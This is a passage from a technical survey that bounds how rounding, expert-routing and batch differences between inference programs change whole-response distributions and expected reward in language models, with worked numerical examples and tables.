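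The bound on the change in logits caused by an activation change δ then becomes K‖δ‖ + J, where J covers the jumps from routing changes. A more precise number format lowers the rounding floor but not J, because it makes routing changes rarer without making each one smaller.

Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, measured such a jump in a small image model that ran 4 of 32 experts. They moved an activation across a routing boundary in ever smaller steps, and the difference in the output did not vanish. They also proved that a random perturbation that grows gradually almost surely meets its first boundary at a tie between two experts, so typically one expert replaces another. Making the router's scores smoother doesn't remove the jumps. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) constructs a router with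 a finite Lipschitz constant in a layer whose output still jumps between +1 and −1.

### How often the experts change

Routing changes are common. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, generated answers to 2,048 maths problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B on SGLang, then processed the same tokens in Megatron, a training program. About 10 percent of the routing decisions differed between the two runs, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

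The mean KL between the two programs was 0.0015, against 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. Ma and colleagues then made the training program reuse the experts that SGLang had chosen, and the KL fell to 0.00075. This comparison is cleaner because the model stays the same, and it implies that routing accounted for about half of the KL. Nearly every token had a swapped expert, so most swaps must matter little, but a few matter a lot. Reusing the experts cut the number of tokens whose probability differed by a large factor to about a tenth of what it had been.

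The damage from quantization splits similarly. Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, simulated 4-bit storage of the keys and values in OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs 8 of 64 experts per token. Gu ran the quantized model once with its own routing and once with the original model's routing. About 31 percent of the increase in prediction error came from routing, although a planned repeat gave 23 percent. Felicio found that routing changes accounted for 7 to 15 percent of the changed top tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with 4-bit weights.

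### What can still be guaranteed about routing

The margin condition also applies to the router. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026) notes that a perturbation smaller than the smallest routing margin leaves the choice of experts unchanged. This margin is the gap between the kth and (k+1)th scores, and the span of the change in scores must stay below it. To guarantee a whole response, this must hold at every layer and for every token. Ma and colleagues' figures suggest that it rarely would, because only 6 percent of tokens kept the same experts throughout.

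A small routing margin is also a poor predictor of harm. Gu found that the margin separated tokens whose experts changed from the rest with a score of 0.772, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among tokens whose experts had changed, it separated harmful changes from the rest with a score of 0.490. Many changes improved the prediction, and on another model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the harmful and helpful changes nearly cancelled out.

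Measuring the logits avoids the problem for any context that both programs have processed, because the measured span already includes the effect of any routing jump. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use such a check during training. They compute the KL between the two programs at every token of a response and discard the whole response if the largest value exceeds a limit. The check covers only the contexts that the response passed through.

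Recording the chosen experts and reusing them gives a stronger guarantee for a second pass over the same text, because with the choice fixed the layer is a smooth function again and has a finite local Lipschitz constant. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls this the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for stable reinforcement learning, and *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system that stores the chosen experts with each generated token. Ma and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3.45 percent. The method makes one program reuse the experts from another program's run, so it gives no guarantee about two programs that each choose their own. During training, experts that the training program would have chosen but the recording omits receive no update, a drawback that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Router Drift Control*.

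Tran Huu and colleagues remove the jump by also running experts whose scores fall just below the cut-off, with weights that fade to zero a small distance below it. In a small language model that ran two experts per token, this added about half an expert per token on average and slightly improved prediction. The resulting function is continuous but can still be steep. If the fading spreads a change of 0.6 over a score range of 0.01, the local Lipschitz constant is about 60.

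## From one token to a whole response

Every bound so far compares two programs at a single token. For a whole response y with tokens y_1, …, y_n to a prompt x, the next-token probabilities multiply:

P(y) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_{n−1}).

Responses vary in length. Cohen and colleagues handle this by treating the end-of-text token as a state that the program never leaves. Both programs then agree exactly at every step after the end, so n can be the maximum response length.

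The per-token TVs do not determine the TV between whole responses. If the distributions from the earlier two-token example (0.6 and 0.4 against 0.55 and 0.45) apply in every context, the TV is 0.05 for one token and 0.0575 for a response of two. If program A instead always writes the same token and program B writes a different one 5 percent of the time at each position, the TV is still 0.05 for one token but 0.0975 for two. A developer who knows only the per-token TVs therefore needs an inequality to bound the TV between whole responses.

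### Switching programs one token at a time

The simplest inequality comes from replacing program A with program B one token at a time. Let H_k be the distribution over responses when A writes the first k tokens and B writes the rest. Then H_n is P_A and H_0 is P_B, the response distributions of A and B.

H_k and H_{k−1} differ only in which program draws token k. Program A writes everything before that token in both cases, so both arrive there with the same contexts, equally often. Program B writes everything after it in both cases and applies the same rule to whatever text it receives, so the later tokens cannot add to the difference. The TV between H_k and H_{k−1} is therefore exactly d_k, the average next-token TV at position k over the contexts that program A reaches. By the triangle inequality,

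TV(P_A, P_B) ≤ d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n.

*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) uses this argument to bound the error of a method that makes a model's text match a given pattern. The argument also works with the two programs swapped, in which case the averages are over the contexts that program B reaches.

A different proof uses a coupling, which draws the two programs' tokens jointly while each program still follows its own distribution. At each position, taking the smaller of the two probabilities for every token and adding them up gives 1 − TV, so the programs can draw the same token with probability 1 − TV. Their contexts match as long as they have drawn the same tokens, so the probability that they first disagree at token k is at most d_k. The probability that they disagree anywhere is therefore at most the sum of the d_k, and the TV between the responses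 is at most this probability.

If the TV at token k is at most ε_k in every context, the coupled programs agree on every token with probability at least (1 − ε_1) × … × (1 − ε_n). *SimpleMark* (2026), which analyses a way of hiding messages in generated text, uses this reasoning to bound the whole-response TV by one minus that product. This bound never exceeds 1, but it requires a limit on the per-token TV in every context, not just on average.

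Both proofs count everything after the first disagreement as lost. Replacing "the" with "that" may leave the final answer unchanged, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out, but other disagreements matter more. In the same paper, changing the number or type of GPUs or the batch size changed a reasoning model's accuracy under greedy decoding in BF16 by up to 9 percent and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens.

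Thinking Machines recorded such a fork. They asked Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding. All the answers agreed for 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". By the thousandth token, there were 80 different texts. After they replaced the matrix and attention code with versions whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also produced a fork by changing the batch around one fixed prompt, but a single prompt cannot show how common forks are.

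### Equal distributions and equal outputs

A TV of zero means that each response is as likely from one program as from the other. The programs can still write different responses in any one run because each draws its tokens at random. Developers who want to reproduce a response usually fix the seed, which determines the sequence of random numbers, and expect the same text.

Two servers with the same seed can't use the coupling described above, because it compares the two distributions at every draw and each server has only its own. How often they disagree depends on how they turn random numbers into tokens. One common method lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose segment contains the random number. Suppose there are 50 equally likely tokens and program B moves 0.01 of probability from the first to the last. The TV is 0.01, but all 49 boundaries shift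 by 0.01, so the programs pick different tokens for 49 percent of random numbers.

The Gumbel method does much better. It adds random noise to each logit and takes the highest total. *Parallel Sampling via Counting* proves that two programs sharing the noise disagree with probability at most

2 TV / (1 + TV),

which is less than 2 percent in this example. *Parallel Sampling via Counting* (2024) also notes that some pairs of distributions reach this limit. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) compares Gumbel sampling with the optimal coupling, whose chance of disagreement is just the TV. In BF16, where the mean TV is 0.010, two seeded runs could therefore part after about 50 tokens on average even with the better method.

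In practice, the disagreements are often rarer and clustered. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that, in thousands of completions requested from OpenAI's interface with fixed seeds, the divergences were sparse and concentrated at a few token positions. A failed replay may therefore come from a single near-tie, and it is weak evidence of how far apart the two distributions are.

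### Adding KL instead

KL behaves better than TV over a long response because a logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum. The logarithm of P_A(y)/P_B(y) is the sum of the log-ratios at the individual tokens. Averaging over the responses that program A writes gives the chain rule:

KL(P_A‖P_B) = k_1 + k_2 + … + k_n,

where k_t is the average next-token KL at position t over the contexts that program A reaches. This is an equality, so it loses nothing. Applying Pinsker's inequality once, to the whole response, gives

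TV(P_A, P_B) ≤ √((k_1 + … + k_n)/2).

If every k_t equals k, the bound is √(nk/2), which grows with the square root of the response length n. Applying Pinsker's inequality at every token and then adding would instead give n√(k/2), which again grows in proportion to n.

In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 against 0.55 and 0.45, the KL per token is 0.0051. For 100 tokens, the KL bound on TV is 0.50, while the sum of the per-token TVs is 5. The true TV is about 0.39. The KL bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens, which reflects cancellation between tokens where the log-ratio favours program A and tokens where it favours program B. Without cancellation, the sum can be the better bound. If program A always writes the same token and program B writes a different one 1 percent of the time, the TV after 10 tokens is 0.096. The sum gives a bound of 0.10, and the KL bound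 is 0.22.

The table applies both routes to the average TV and KL that Wu and Xu measured against FP32. For each format, it uses the fused-attention implementation that differed most from FP32, which was Transformers for BF16 (TV 0.01014, KL 0.00080) and vLLM for FP16 (TV 0.00125, KL 0.0000117). These averages are for the first token, so the table extrapolates by assuming they are the same for every later token.

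| Response length | BF16, sum of TVs | BF16, KL route | FP16, sum of TVs | FP16, KL route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0013 | 0.0024 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0.076 |
| 4,096 | 41.5 | 1.28 | 5.1 | 0.15 |

The summed bound is tighter than the KL bound only for responses of up to three tokens. For BF16, the summed bound exceeds 1 after about 100 tokens and the KL bound after 2,500. At 4,096 tokens, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still bounds the BF16 TV by 0.98, but this tells us almost nothing because TV cannot exceed 1. For FP16, the KL bound stays below 1 until about 170,000 tokens.

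Starting from the logits alone gives a much looser bound. If S is the span divided by the temperature, the softmax lemma bounds the KL at each token by S²/8, and the KL route then gives S√n/4. With a span of 0.51 in every context, which is twice BF16's mean largest logit difference, this bound exceeds 1 after about 60 tokens at temperature 1. Cohen and colleagues combine the same steps with their Euclidean bound on KL and get ‖ε‖₂√(n/8).

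The KL bound can't be used with greedy decoding, because the KL is infinite wherever the two programs choose different tokens. The sum still applies, with d_k now the share of contexts in which the top token changes. Wu and Xu measured a share of 1.8 percent for BF16 on Transformers, and at that rate the sum passes 1 after 56 tokens.

### Which contexts the average must cover

The chain rule requires averaging KL(A‖B) over the contexts that program A reaches when it writes responses. A developer can do this by sampling responses from A, running program B on the same tokens, and adding up the per-token KLs. Measurements on encyclopedia text or on prompts alone don't meet this requirement because they average over other contexts.

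The available KL measurements on whole responses are close to Wu and Xu's first-token figure of 0.0008 for BF16, though they come from other models and pairs of programs. Thinking Machines trained a model on responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and in the run that corrected for the numerical mismatch, the KL between the sampling and training programs stayed near 0.001 with occasional spikes. Ma and colleagues measured 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B on maths answers.

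Rare contexts are harder to check. Li and colleagues construct a case in which one context occurs with a small probability and has a KL of 1, while all other contexts have a KL of 0. The response-level KL equals that small probability, so it can be tiny despite a large disagreement in one context. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 passes through a context with a KL of 5. This adds 0.005 to the response-level KL, a large addition to the 0.0117 that the FP16 average implies for 1,000 tokens. There is a 61 percent chance that a test on 500 responses would include none that pass through that context.

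TV limits the damage. If program A's responses pass through the troublesome contexts with total probability p, those responses add at most p to the TV, however large the KL is there. The bound becomes

TV(P_A, P_B) ≤ p + √((KL summed over the other contexts)/2).

In the example, p is 0.001, so the FP16 limit at 1,000 tokens would rise only from 0.076 to 0.077.

Numerical differences may also be larger at later tokens than at the first. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how batch-dependent rounding differences pass from one decoding step to the next, and attention sums over more terms as the context grows. Wu and Xu's tests of long prompts gave mixed results, but those prompts had at most 78 tokens. The bound grows only with the square root of the total KL. If the KL per token rose steadily to twice its initial value over a 1,000-token BF16 response, the bound would rise from 0.63 to 0.77.

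When batches vary from run to run, a server behaves like a program picked at random from many. The TV to this mixture is at most the average TV to its members, and the same is true of KL. Both routes therefore remain valid, provided the text does not influence how the server forms its batches.

### Estimating the response-level TV directly

A developer who can run both programs can also estimate the response-level TV without either bound. Price and colleagues use the identity

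TV(P_A, P_B) = average over program A's responses of max(0, 1 − P_B(y)/P_A(y)).

The developer samples a response from program A, computes its probability under each program by multiplying the next-token probabilities, and records the quantity inside the average. This quantity always lies between 0 and 1, so by a standard concentration inequality, about 740 independent responses are enough to estimate the TV to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, whatever the response length or vocabulary size.

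If a server's probabilities vary with its batches, comparing the server with itself gives a positive distance unless the developer averages over repeated calls. Price and colleagues designed a method for this case. The number of calls it needs grows roughly with n + n²σ², where n is the response length in tokens and σ is the relative standard deviation of the probabilities. At the 1.9 percent they measured on vLLM, the second term exceeds the first for responses longer than about 2,800 tokens.

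### Tools and other environments

Models often use tools, such as a search engine, whose replies enter the context. The probability of the whole exchange is then the product of the probabilities of the model's tokens and of the tool's replies. If the tool responds to the same text in the same way whichever program wrote it, its reply probabilities are identical under both programs, so its tokens add nothing to the sum of TVs or to the KL, even if its replies are random. An exchange with 200 tokens from the model and 50,000 from a search engine counts as n = 200, although the long context may raise the KL at each of those 200 tokens.

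This fails when the environment reacts to something other than text. Wu and Xu ran BF16 one prompt at a time and measured a 95th-percentile latency of 434 milliseconds on Transformers and 19 milliseconds on vLLM. A game that skips a player's turn after 100 milliseconds would skip at least about 5 percent of turns on Transformers, and possibly almost none on vLLM. Each turn adds the difference between the two skip rates to the sum, even if the logits are identical. With a difference of 0.05, the sum reaches 1 after 20 turns.

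### Feeding back numbers instead of tokens

When two programs choose the same token, their next input is identical, and only their stored keys and values still carry the earlier rounding differences. Some newer methods don't choose a token. Soft Thinking, for example, feeds back the average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, so a rounding difference in the probabilities carries over into the next input.

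The output of one step is now the input of the next, and Lipschitz constants multiply across steps as they do across layers. If each step multiplies an existing difference by at most K and adds at most r of its own, the difference after n steps is at most

r × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

With K = 0.5 this never exceeds 2r. With K = 1.35 it is about 30 trillion times r after 100 steps.

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (October 2026) observed both regimes by holding the prompt fixed and repeatedly feeding Qwen2.5-0.5B its own average embedding while varying the temperature and the strength of a steering vector. The loop settled into repeating text under some settings and was chaotic under others, meaning that nearby states kept separating.

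Jones then ran 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout. The two runs separated by more than 1 percent of the state's size in 190 of the chaotic loops, but stayed within that distance for all 1,500 steps in 182 of the repeating loops. When the matrix shapes stayed the same, every pair of runs was identical bit for bit. In BF16, the two runs separated within one or two steps in nearly all loops, including the repeating ones.

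Multiplying one constant per step gave a bound as uninformative as multiplying one per layer. On one grid of settings, the median bound allowed a difference to grow about 20-fold per step in chaotic loops, where the actual median growth was about 1.35-fold, and 13-fold in repeating loops. In a sample of 24 loops, computing one constant for 32 consecutive steps together removed almost all of the excess, because it accounts for the direction of the difference after each step.

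To test whether the differences affect answers, Jones ran Soft Thinking with its published settings on Qwen2.5-7B, using 256 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. Jones fixed the design before collecting the data. Reducing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed the answers to 21 percent of the problems. When both runs received the same recorded averages instead of their own, 6 percent differed, so most of the effect came from the feedback. With ordinary greedy reasoning in text, 2.3 percent of answers changed.

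However, the 21 percent does not isolate the effect of continuous inputs. Feeding back only the most probable token in the same pipeline changed 17.6 percent of answers, and the difference from 21 percent was not statistically significant. The pipeline solved only 22 to 30 percent of the problems, against 89 percent for ordinary greedy reasoning. The batch size changed whether an answer was correct in only 6.2 percent of cases.

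Three reasoning models solved 74 to 90 percent of the problems, but a different batch size changed 14.5 to 28.9 percent of their Soft Thinking answers and 10.2 to 21.5 percent of their answers with ordinary sampled reasoning. Nearly all of these changes came from problems on which at least one run hit its token limit. When both runs finished within the limit, the batch size changed 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers and none of 477 sampled ones. After the limit on reasoning was raised from 1,536 to 4,096 steps for one of these models, the batch size still changed 8.6 percent of its Soft Thinking answers and 17.2 percent of its sampled ones on 128 problems.

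## From a change in probabilities to a change in expected reward

Suppose a grader gives every response y a reward r(y) between a and b. The expected rewards of programs A and B differ by

sum over all responses y of (P_A(y) − P_B(y)) × r(y).

The probability differences sum to zero, so subtracting the midpoint of a and b from every reward leaves this total unchanged. Every shifted reward then lies within (b − a)/2 of zero, and the absolute probability differences add up to twice the TV. Therefore

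|change in expected reward| ≤ (b − a) × TV(P_A, P_B).

For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward can change by at most the TV. For rewards between −R and R, the limit is 2R × TV, which Wu and Xu prove for a single token. The limit depends only on the width of the range, so it is the same for an exam marked from −50 to 50 as for one marked from 0 to 100.

For some graders, the difference in average reward equals the limit. In the two-token example, if a grader gives 100 points for the first token, program A averages 60 points and program B averages 55. The TV is 0.05, so the limit is also 5 points. If the grader gives the points for the second token instead, program B averages 5 points more than program A. In general, a grader reaches the limit if it gives b to every response that program A is more likely to write than program B, and a to all the others.

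Most graders are far from this worst case because they give the same mark to many different wordings. In Jones's Soft Thinking test, for example, most of the answers that changed with the batch size kept the same mark.

### All the links in one inequality

Let s be the largest span of the logit difference in any context. The KL route limits the TV between whole responses to s√n/(4T), so with the reward step the chain becomes

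|change in expected reward| ≤ (b − a) × min( 1, s√n / (4T) ).

A developer who can't measure s can bound it by 2(K‖δ‖ + F + J). Here δ is any deliberate edit to the activations, K is the Lipschitz constant from the edited layer to the logits in the maximum norm, F is the sum of the two programs' rounding floors, and J covers jumps from expert routing. The inequality depends on these assumptions:

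- Both programs receive identical tokens and sample at the same temperature, which is above zero. If they truncate the distribution, they keep the same tokens.
- The limit s holds in every context that program A can reach while it writes.
- If s comes from a Lipschitz constant, K is valid for every activation that the model produces and for edits as large as δ.
- Tools and other parts of the environment react only to the text.
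- One grader scores both programs, looks only at the prompt and the response, and has a known range.

On a 100-point exam with answers of 1,000 tokens, the expected score under FP16 could fall by at most 52 points if the largest logit difference never exceeded its mean of 0.033 in any context. The same calculation for BF16 gives a limit above 100 points, which is vacuous. Starting from the measured KL instead of the logits gives tighter limits, 7.6 points for FP16 and 63 for BF16, because it avoids the slack in the softmax lemma.

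### A published theorem with the same steps

Cohen and colleagues extend these inequalities from logits to reward in a single theorem. Their logit difference comes from approximating an ideal policy, which maximizes the expected reward minus τ times the KL from the base model, where τ is a positive constant. The ideal policy multiplies the base model's probability of each response by exp(r/τ), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. This is equivalent to adding a context-dependent correction to the logits at each token, which they replace with one fixed vector for all contexts.

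Suppose that in every context, the difference between the fixed vector and the ideal correction has Euclidean norm at most c after subtracting the best constant. The Euclidean bound on the KL at each token, combined with the chain rule and Pinsker's inequality, then implies that the TV over n tokens is at most c√(n/8). If rewards lie between 0 and R, the expected rewards therefore differ by at most Rc√(n/8).

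This is the cost of using a fixed vector. The theorem subtracts it from the amount by which the ideal policy must beat the base model:

improvement over the base model ≥ (V/R) × (1 − exp(−R/τ)) − Rc√(n/8).

V is the variance of the reward under the base model, averaged over prompts. To derive the first term, Cohen and colleagues gradually raise the weight on the reward from 0 to 1/τ. The expected reward grows at a rate equal to the reward's current variance, which can't shrink faster than exp(−R × weight).

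For example, if a base model answers every question correctly half the time, V is 0.25, and with R = τ = 1 the first term is 0.158. For responses of 1,000 tokens and c = 0.01, the amount subtracted is 0.112, which leaves a guaranteed improvement of 0.046. At c = 0.02 the amount subtracted is 0.224, which exceeds the first term, so no improvement is guaranteed. Because c is a Euclidean length over the whole vocabulary, c = 0.01 limits the typical error to about 0.00003 per logit in a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. In Wu and Xu's test, FP16 rounding produced a Euclidean difference of 2.25, and at that size the TV limit exceeds 1 from the second token.

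A larger range R makes both terms worse, because R divides the gain and multiplies the loss. Cohen and colleagues consider a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus a penalty for length. If the penalty is the number of tokens, up to 2,048, the range is 2,049. Dividing the penalty by 2,048 reduces the range to 2.

The theorem doesn't cover the accuracy experiments because their reward, 0 for a correct answer and minus infinity for a wrong one, has no finite range.

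### Rewards with no useful limit

Suppose program A writes one particular response once in a million times, and the grader gives that response a million points and every other response zero. Program A's expected reward is 1. If program B writes that response twice in a million times, its expected reward is 2, although the TV is only 0.000001. The inequality still holds because the range is a million, but if the grader's scores had no upper limit, the change in expected reward could be arbitrarily large for the same TV.

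A small KL divergence between two policies doesn't guarantee a small change in expected reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies policies trained on an imperfect reward with a penalty on their KL from a base model. If the reward's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies with a small KL earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

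A policy can gain a lot of expected reward while its KL divergence from the base model stays small, because moving a little probability to a rare response adds little KL. If a policy raises a response's probability from q to p, and both are small, the KL is roughly p ln(p/q). Suppose the base model reaches a reward of at least x with probability 1/x². A policy that reaches rewards of a million with probability 0.001 adds about 1,000 to the expected reward, with a KL of about 0.02. A policy that reaches rewards of a billion with probability 0.000001 adds the same 1,000 with a KL of about 0.00003.

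Kwa and colleagues also measured the extreme scores of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. The problem doesn't arise for pass/fail grading. A developer can remove it from other rewards by clipping them to a fixed range, although this changes what the reward measures.

### Using the variance of the reward

A different inequality replaces the range with the variance. Let w(y) = P_B(y)/P_A(y). The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (w − 1)² over program A's responses. The change in expected reward is the average of (w − 1) × (r − mean reward) over the same responses, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

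|change in expected reward| ≤ √( χ² × variance of the reward under A ).

In the million-point example, the variance is about a million and χ² is about one millionth, so the limit is 1, which is the actual change. A lemma in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the lowest mean a distribution can have within a given χ² of the original. For small χ², this is the original mean minus √(variance × χ²), so the inequality is tight in that case.

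For bounded rewards, using the variance also gives a tighter limit than the TV when the score is reliably high or low. For small differences, χ² is about twice the KL. Extrapolating the FP16 average to 1,000 tokens, as before, gives a χ² of about 0.024. If program A passes 95 percent of the questions, the variance is 0.0475 and the limit is 3.4 points out of 100, compared with 7.6 from the TV. With a pass rate of 50 percent, the two limits are almost equal.

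However, χ² can grow exponentially with the length of the response. If it is at most c at each token in every context, then 1 + χ² for a response of n tokens is at most (1 + c)^n. For BF16 at 4,096 tokens, this allows a χ² of about 700, which makes the bound vacuous. χ² is also infinite if program B can produce a response that program A can't, as may happen when they truncate differently.

### Measuring how far apart two responses are

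TV treats any two distinct responses as completely different, even if one gives a building's height as 20.0 metres and the other as 20.1. The Wasserstein distance, W₁, accounts for how close the responses are. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it requires a definition of distance between responses.

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, which *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) uses for rewards, states that W₁ equals the largest difference in average value that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can have under the two distributions. If the reward has Lipschitz constant L in the chosen distance, then

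|change in expected reward| ≤ L × W₁(P_A, P_B).

Suppose program A always writes 20.0 and program B always writes 20.1, and the grader deducts 0.01 points per metre of error from a maximum of 1. The Wasserstein limit is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The TV is 1, so the TV limit is the whole range of the reward.

This argument fails for pass/fail grading. If the grader passes any answer of at least 20.05, then moving from 20.0 to 20.1 changes the reward from 0 to 1, a slope of 10. Moving from 20.04 to 20.06 gives a slope of 50, and closer pairs give steeper slopes, so no finite L exists. The TV inequality still holds because the only property of the reward it uses is its range.

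Measuring distance by the number of characters that differ between two texts makes L finite again, because different texts are then at least 1 apart and a pass/fail reward has L = 1. But any probability that moves from one text to another then moves a distance of at least 1, so W₁ is at least as large as the TV, and the Wasserstein bound for this reward is no tighter than the TV bound. If every two different responses are exactly 1 apart, W₁ equals the TV, and any reward with range b − a has Lipschitz constant at most b − a. The TV inequality is therefore a special case of the Wasserstein inequality.

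Researchers have used the Wasserstein approach mainly for decision processes, in which an agent moves from state to state and earns a reward at each step. The value of a state is the expected total reward from that state on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1. *DeepMDP* (2019) attributes the conditions that make the value Lipschitz to Hinderer (2005) and to *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi et al., 2018).

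Suppose that two states at distance d give rewards that differ by at most K_R × d, and that the distributions of their next states are at most K_P × d apart in W₁. The difference in reward is at most K_R × d now, γK_P times that at the next step, and so on. The sum is

d × K_R / (1 − γK_P), provided that γK_P is below 1.

With γ = 0.9 and K_P = 1, the constant is 10K_R. With K_P = 1.2, the sum diverges and the argument gives no bound. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), the condition is stricter if the agent's choices vary with the state, because a small change in the state then also changes its actions. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the state.

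These conditions suit states such as a robot's position and speed. In text, changing one digit of a maths problem can change the correct answer, so a small distance between contexts guarantees little about the reward.

### Counting only the tokens that matter

The response-level TV treats a difference in a filler word like a difference in the final answer. The performance difference lemma instead weights each token by its effect on the reward. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) introduced the lemma for decision processes.

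Let V_t be the expected reward if program A takes over a response after its first t tokens. Then V_0 is program A's expected reward, V_n is the reward of the finished response, and for any response

r(y) − V_0 = (V_1 − V_0) + (V_2 − V_1) + … + (V_n − V_{n−1}).

Each bracket is the advantage of one token, which is how much that token raises or lowers the expected reward compared with letting program A choose. Averaging over the responses that program B writes gives the lemma:

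expected reward of B − expected reward of A = sum over t of the average advantage of B's token t.

This is an equality, so it adds no slack. The version in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) also treats all the earlier text as the state.

The lemma gives a bound because, in any context, the advantages average to zero over program A's choices. By the same argument that gave the TV inequality, their average over program B's choices is at most their range times the next-token TV. That range is never wider than b − a, so this bound is at least as tight as adding up the per-token TVs. *OSIL* (2026) uses the form 2 × (largest absolute advantage) × TV for each step.

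Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens with a TV of 0.01 at each. At 990 of them, the choice of token changes the chance of a correct answer by at most 0.01, and at the other 10 by at most 0.5. The expected reward then changes by at most 0.01 × (990 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.5) = 0.149. Adding the TVs gives a bound of 10, and the bound from KL is 0.63 at BF16's average KL.

This calculation is somewhat less useful with a real vocabulary. The range of advantages over all tokens is rarely small, because ending the response halfway through would lose the mark at almost any position. Weighting each token's advantage by the difference between its two probabilities solves this, because neither program is likely to end the response there. The developer must still estimate the advantages by generating many continuations from many positions, which can take more computation than running the exam on both programs.

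The lemma is more useful when the structure of the task limits the advantages. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that writes a program, sees a failed test and tries again, with a reward between 0 and 1 on every turn. An ideal programmer can repair bad code on the next turn, so one bad turn lowers the ideal policy's total reward by at most 1, however many turns remain.

Chen and colleagues train the model with earlier turns written by a reference model, and bound the resulting loss in expected reward. If the KL divergence between the two models is at most η on every turn, the bound over N turns is of order N√η. Summing the KL divergences before applying Pinsker's inequality improves this to √(Nη). With N = 8 and η = 0.01, the bounds are 0.8 and 0.28, before constants.

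### A test on four sets of prompts

In *Entropy-informed Decoding*, Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026) measured how the probability of a continuation changes when the next-token distribution shifts. Their decoding method explores more candidate tokens where the model is uncertain, and their proof assumes that similar next-token distributions lead to similar scores later.

They took 100 prompts, 25 each from GSM8K and MATH500 (maths), HumanEval (programming) and SciBench (science). For each prompt they generated a continuation greedily, added small random perturbations to the prompt's embeddings, and recorded the total variation distance between the old and new next-token distributions. They compared this with the change in the continuation's log-likelihood.

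A straight line through the origin had a slope of about 0.04, and 95 percent of the individual ratios were below about 1.5. For a TV of 0.01, the slope gives a typical change in expected reward of 0.0004, while the 95 percent limit allows a change of up to 0.015. These differ by a factor of nearly 40, so a single slope describes the data poorly.

The test gives only limited support for the reward step. Random perturbations are unlikely to find the most sensitive directions, and log-likelihood varies smoothly, whereas an exam mark can jump. Evans and colleagues warn that their assumption may fail for discontinuous rewards. The TV inequality covers those rewards, but it requires the TV between whole responses, which a test of the next token doesn't provide.

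### Rare and severe outcomes

A program can have a high average reward and still produce a disastrous response on rare occasions. If program A produces some harmful response once in a million times, a TV of 0.01 between A and B allows program B to produce it about once in a hundred times. This is because TV bounds the absolute change in an event's probability, and the bound is the same however rare the event is.

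By the softmax lemma, a token's probability changes by a factor of at most exp(S), where S = span/T, so an event that is rare in a single token stays rare. But these factors multiply across tokens, so the bound for a response of n tokens is exp(nS). At a span of 0.514, twice BF16's mean largest logit difference, the bound is a factor of 1.67 for one token and about 170 for ten.

The KL gives a third limit. Sorting all responses into those that contain the event and those that don't can't increase the KL, so program B's probability q and program A's probability p for the event satisfy

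q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(P_B‖P_A).

The table applies all three to an event that program A produces one time in a million. It uses Wu and Xu's BF16 averages for every token and assumes that the KL is the same in both directions. The ratio column also assumes that the span never exceeds 0.514, although real spans sometimes do.

| Response length | Limit from the ratio bound | Limit from KL | Limit from TV |
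|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000017 | 0.00019 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.00017 | 0.0013 | 0.063 |
| 100 | none | 0.0098 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | none | 0.078 | 0.63 |

The ratio bound is the best of the three for very short outputs, such as a single decision to approve or refuse. For longer text, the KL limit is much tighter than the TV limit, but it still allows the event to become thousands of times more likely. No limit in the table guarantees that a one-in-a-million event stays that rare over a long response.

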